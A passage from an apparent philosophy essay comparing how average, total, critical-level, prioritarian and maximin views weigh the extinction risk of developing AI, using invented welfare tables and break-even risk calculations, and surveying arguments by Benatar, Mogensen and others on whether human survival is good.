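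Treating all positions as equally likely fails in a similar case, and only the outcome-by-outcome method always avoids this failure. Gustafsson and Mogensen call the resulting principle ex post average utilitarianism. However, it can favour an option under which every generation can expect less, given that it exists. They reply that a party has no reason to care about these expectations, because she is not equally likely to belong to every generation that might exist. The argument assumes that the parties maximize expected utility, so Harsanyi's followers can use it to decide which people to average over, but it gives Rawls's followers no reason to adopt Harsanyi's approach.

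### A gamble that includes later people

Let a unit of people be 800 million, so that ten units are alive today. Ninety more will live later if humanity survives. The welfare numbers are invented and describe whole lives, so people whom AI kills still have 8 for the years they lived:

| | Units of people who ever live from now on | Welfare of each | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgo AI | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
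| Develop it, success | 100 | 20 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Develop it, everyone dies | 10 | 8 | 8 | 80 |

An average utilitarian develops AI if 20 × (1 − p) + 8 × p is more than 10, so her break-even risk is 10/12, or about 83%. A total utilitarian develops it if 2,000 × (1 − p) + 80 × p is more than 1,000, so her break-even risk is 1,000/1,920, or about 52%. The two differ because the ninety units of people who never live if humanity goes extinct do not affect average welfare, which falls only from 10 to 8, but they account for more than nine tenths of the loss in total welfare.

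The methods that Gustafsson and Mogensen reject allow greater risks. Someone who averages what each unit can expect if it exists would accept any risk short of certain extinction, because the later units have 20 whenever they exist. Someone who treats all positions as equally likely would accept a risk of up to 98%.

A total utilitarian can be less cautious than an average utilitarian. If successful AI also increased the later population to 1,000 units living at 20, the total would be 20,000 and she would accept a risk of up to 95%, while the average utilitarian's limit would stay at 83%. Without this larger population, a critical level above 0 also raises the total utilitarian's limit, because the lives that extinction prevents are then worth less. A critical level of 5 raises it to 68%.

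So far the only alternative to launching now has been never to develop AI. Suppose developers can also wait while one unit of people lives out its life at 10, and safety research in the meantime cuts the risk to 1%. If the launch then succeeds, that unit has 10 and the other 99 have 20, a total of 1,990. If it fails, that unit has 10 and the ten units then alive have 8, a total of 90. The expected total is 0.99 × 1,990 + 0.01 × 90 = 1,971. Launching now has an expected total of 2,000 − 1,920 × p, which is lower whenever p is above about 1.5%.

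The same person would therefore accept a 50% risk if the alternative were never to have AI, but would refuse a 2% risk if a short wait could halve it. By waiting, each person loses 10, or half a percent of the 2,000 at stake, but gains about 19 for every percentage point of risk removed.

Her patience comes mostly from counting later people, since an average utilitarian who counts them too is nearly as patient:

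| Whose lives count | Highest risk accepted if the alternative is never | Present risk above which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 83% | 9% |
| Everyone who lives from now on, by average welfare | 83% | 1.8% |
| Everyone who lives from now on, by total welfare | 52% | 1.5% |

The wait means that one unit in ten misses the benefits if we count only the people alive now, but one in a hundred if we count everyone. The short delays that Bostrom calculated for people alive now would therefore be too short for someone who counts later generations. If the future held 10,000 units instead of 100, a total utilitarian would accept a delay of one unit to remove just 0.005 percentage points of risk.

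She would also wait only if waiting lowered the risk enough. If it cut the risk only from 5% to 4.8%, she would launch. If waiting itself carried a 1% risk of extinction from war or a pandemic, her threshold would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%.

The average utilitarian's limits also depend on whether people who have already died are counted, as they are by Gustafsson and Mogensen, whose parties might be anyone who ever lives. Suppose 1,000 units of people lived in the past at a welfare of 2. The average is then 2.73 if people forgo AI, 3.64 if AI succeeds and 2.06 if it kills everyone, so the break-even risk falls from 83% to 58%. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites a result by Tarsney and Thomas that explains this. When a very large population exists whatever we do, average utilitarians choose roughly as critical-level utilitarians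 would if they set the critical level at that population's average welfare. A critical level of 2 gives a limit of 57% here.

Critics find it absurd that the acceptable risk should depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. They also cite Parfit's case in which tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing but promise that any children will suffer slightly less. Average utilitarians must say that it would be better to have the children. Mogensen and his colleagues found that non-philosophers often agreed with this when they compared concrete populations, although in the abstract they rated adding such people as somewhat bad (3.31 on a scale where 4 was neutral). Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that the parties care only about their own interests, so these objections would not change their choice. They concede that the objections may still count against deriving justice from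 such a choice at all.

### The worst life in any future

A party who follows maximin compares futures by their worst lives, and any long future probably contains some terrible ones. Suppose that lives below 0 are not worth living and that, if humanity survives, one later unit lives at −5 with or without AI. The worst position is then −5 if people forgo AI, −5 if AI succeeds, and 8 if AI kills everyone now. Maximin therefore ranks extinction first, although it seemed to forbid any risk of extinction.

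The philosopher David Benatar accepts this conclusion. In *Grim news from the original position* (2007), he argues that the only way to improve the position of people whose lives are not worth living is never to create them, and that as long as people have children, some of those children will have such lives. He infers that Rawlsians must want no more people to be created. Others who noticed this implication took it as a refutation of maximin, but Benatar counts it in the rule's favour because he thinks it is always better never to come into existence.

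One reply is to count never existing as a position. If never existing has a value of 0 and the worst later life has a welfare of 3, every future leaves some possible people at 0, so the worst positions are equal. The usual tie-breaker favours survival, because survival leaves fewer possible people at 0. But the reply fails if the worst later life has a welfare of −5, because never existing is better than that, and a party who follows maximin still prefers extinction.

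Another reply is that somebody in the past has probably already had a life as bad as any in the future. If so, extinction could not raise the minimum among everyone who ever lives, and a party who follows maximin would be indifferent between extinction and survival. But the tie-breaker weakens this reply, because each further terrible life counts against survival.

Len Doyal, in a review of Benatar's book, argued that rational parties might choose to exist if their lives held enough good and not too much harm. Benatar answers that Doyal does not say whether he denies that maximin leads to extinction or that the parties would choose maximin. The answer is fair, because anyone who accepts some risk of a bad life for the sake of a good one has rejected maximin. Baum (2008), in *Better to exist*, argued that sound ethical reasoning gives grounds to reject Benatar's claim. Benatar, in *Grim news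 for an unoriginal position*, replied that Baum had misstated his arguments and otherwise merely asserted the opposite.

Rawls can avoid this problem more easily, because he did not use maximin between generations. *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* notes that he never discussed existential risk, and argues that his parties would care greatly about reducing it because it threatens both present and future people. That is plausible if the parties use a different rule for later generations. But then someone who uses maximin to argue against AI can apply it only to people alive now, not to the unborn. Pettigrew similarly argues that cautious people may prefer extinction, but his argument depends on how likely the terrible futures are.

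### Other views of human survival

Benatar also argues for extinction without using the veil. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. Many philosophers accept a related view, the procreation asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy life makes it neither better nor worse. If humanity continues, some lives will be miserable, and on this view the happy ones do not make up for them, so extinction seems better.

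Mogensen finds a gap in this reasoning, which assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to something bad. Compare three outcomes:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 5 | Never exists |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

Under the asymmetry, the unequal pair is not worse than Ann alone, because it only adds a life worth living. The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, because it has more welfare and shares it equally. So the equal pair is not worse than Ann alone, even though Ann loses 1 and adding Bob's life is supposed to be neutral. Adding neutral lives can therefore offset a loss, and the misery of some future people need not make survival worse.

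Adding people can also stop a gain to someone else from making the outcome better. Suppose that Ann has 6 and Bob has 1. It would be better if both had 5, but that would not be better than Ann alone at 5. So the pair at 6 and 1 is not better than Ann alone at 5 either, even though Ann has gained. People who accept the asymmetry will therefore find it hard to show that survival is good because of art, science or anything else that future people might achieve. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a position between the two, that extinction is neither better nor worse when other things are equal. She warns that those who think extinction is worse will find it hard to avoid saying that survival can be better even when it makes things much worse for many existing or future people.

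Mogensen's survey covers several other views, and most of them give a conditional answer:

| View | When humanity's survival is better |
|---|---|
| Negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering | If human extinction would leave more suffering |
| Total utilitarianism | If it adds more good than bad, counting animals |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | If the lives it adds are above the critical level on balance |
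| Average utilitarianism | If it raises the average |
| Prioritarianism | As for total utilitarianism, but bad lives weigh more |
| Egalitarianism | Perhaps never, as far as equality is concerned |
| Perfectionism, which values human excellence | If later achievements keep up the standard, on one way of adding them up |
| Conservatism, which values keeping what is valuable | If humanity is worth preserving |

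Philosophers often object that negative utilitarians should welcome a weapon that painlessly killed all humans. The objection works only if the weapon killed animals too, since they would otherwise be left to suffer.

Animals also complicate total utilitarianism. Populations of land vertebrates have fallen by an average of 28% over forty years, and if wild animals have lives worth living, a world without humans might hold more total welfare. If their lives are worse than not existing, the decline makes the world better. Critical-level utilitarians may welcome the decline even if the animals' lives are slightly good, because those lives probably fall below any critical level high enough to be worth adopting. They would also object to a future of digital minds that exist for only minutes or hours, however many there were.

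A prioritarian can be much more cautious about the gamble than a total utilitarian. If she adds up the square roots of people's welfare in the hundred-unit example, forgoing AI scores 316, success 447 and extinction 28. Her break-even risk of extinction is then 31%, compared with 52% for the total utilitarian.

An egalitarian may think human survival makes things worse in one respect, because every new person adds more inequalities. But if she also values each pair of people who are equally well off, or measures inequality by an average, a larger population can be better. Mogensen still finds the assumptions behind the pessimistic conclusion credible for anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself.

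Perfectionists have a less obvious reason for doubt. A species that went on living comfortably after its best work might lower its average excellence, much as Francis Ford Coppola's career as a director would arguably have been a greater achievement if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now*. Mogensen thinks averaging suits excellence better than it suits welfare.

Some philosophers want to explain why extinction is bad without counting the people who would never be born. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) report in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick both deny that the loss of those good lives makes causing extinction wrong. Frick offers a conservative argument instead, holding that humanity's intellectual and moral capacities make it valuable in itself, and that people who recognise this value will care whether humanity lasts. Mogensen replies that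 humanity is also capable of profound evil, and that Robert Nozick thought that after the Holocaust its end would no longer be a special tragedy. A consistent conservative would also have to mourn the species that humans are destroying, which may be as worth preserving as humanity.
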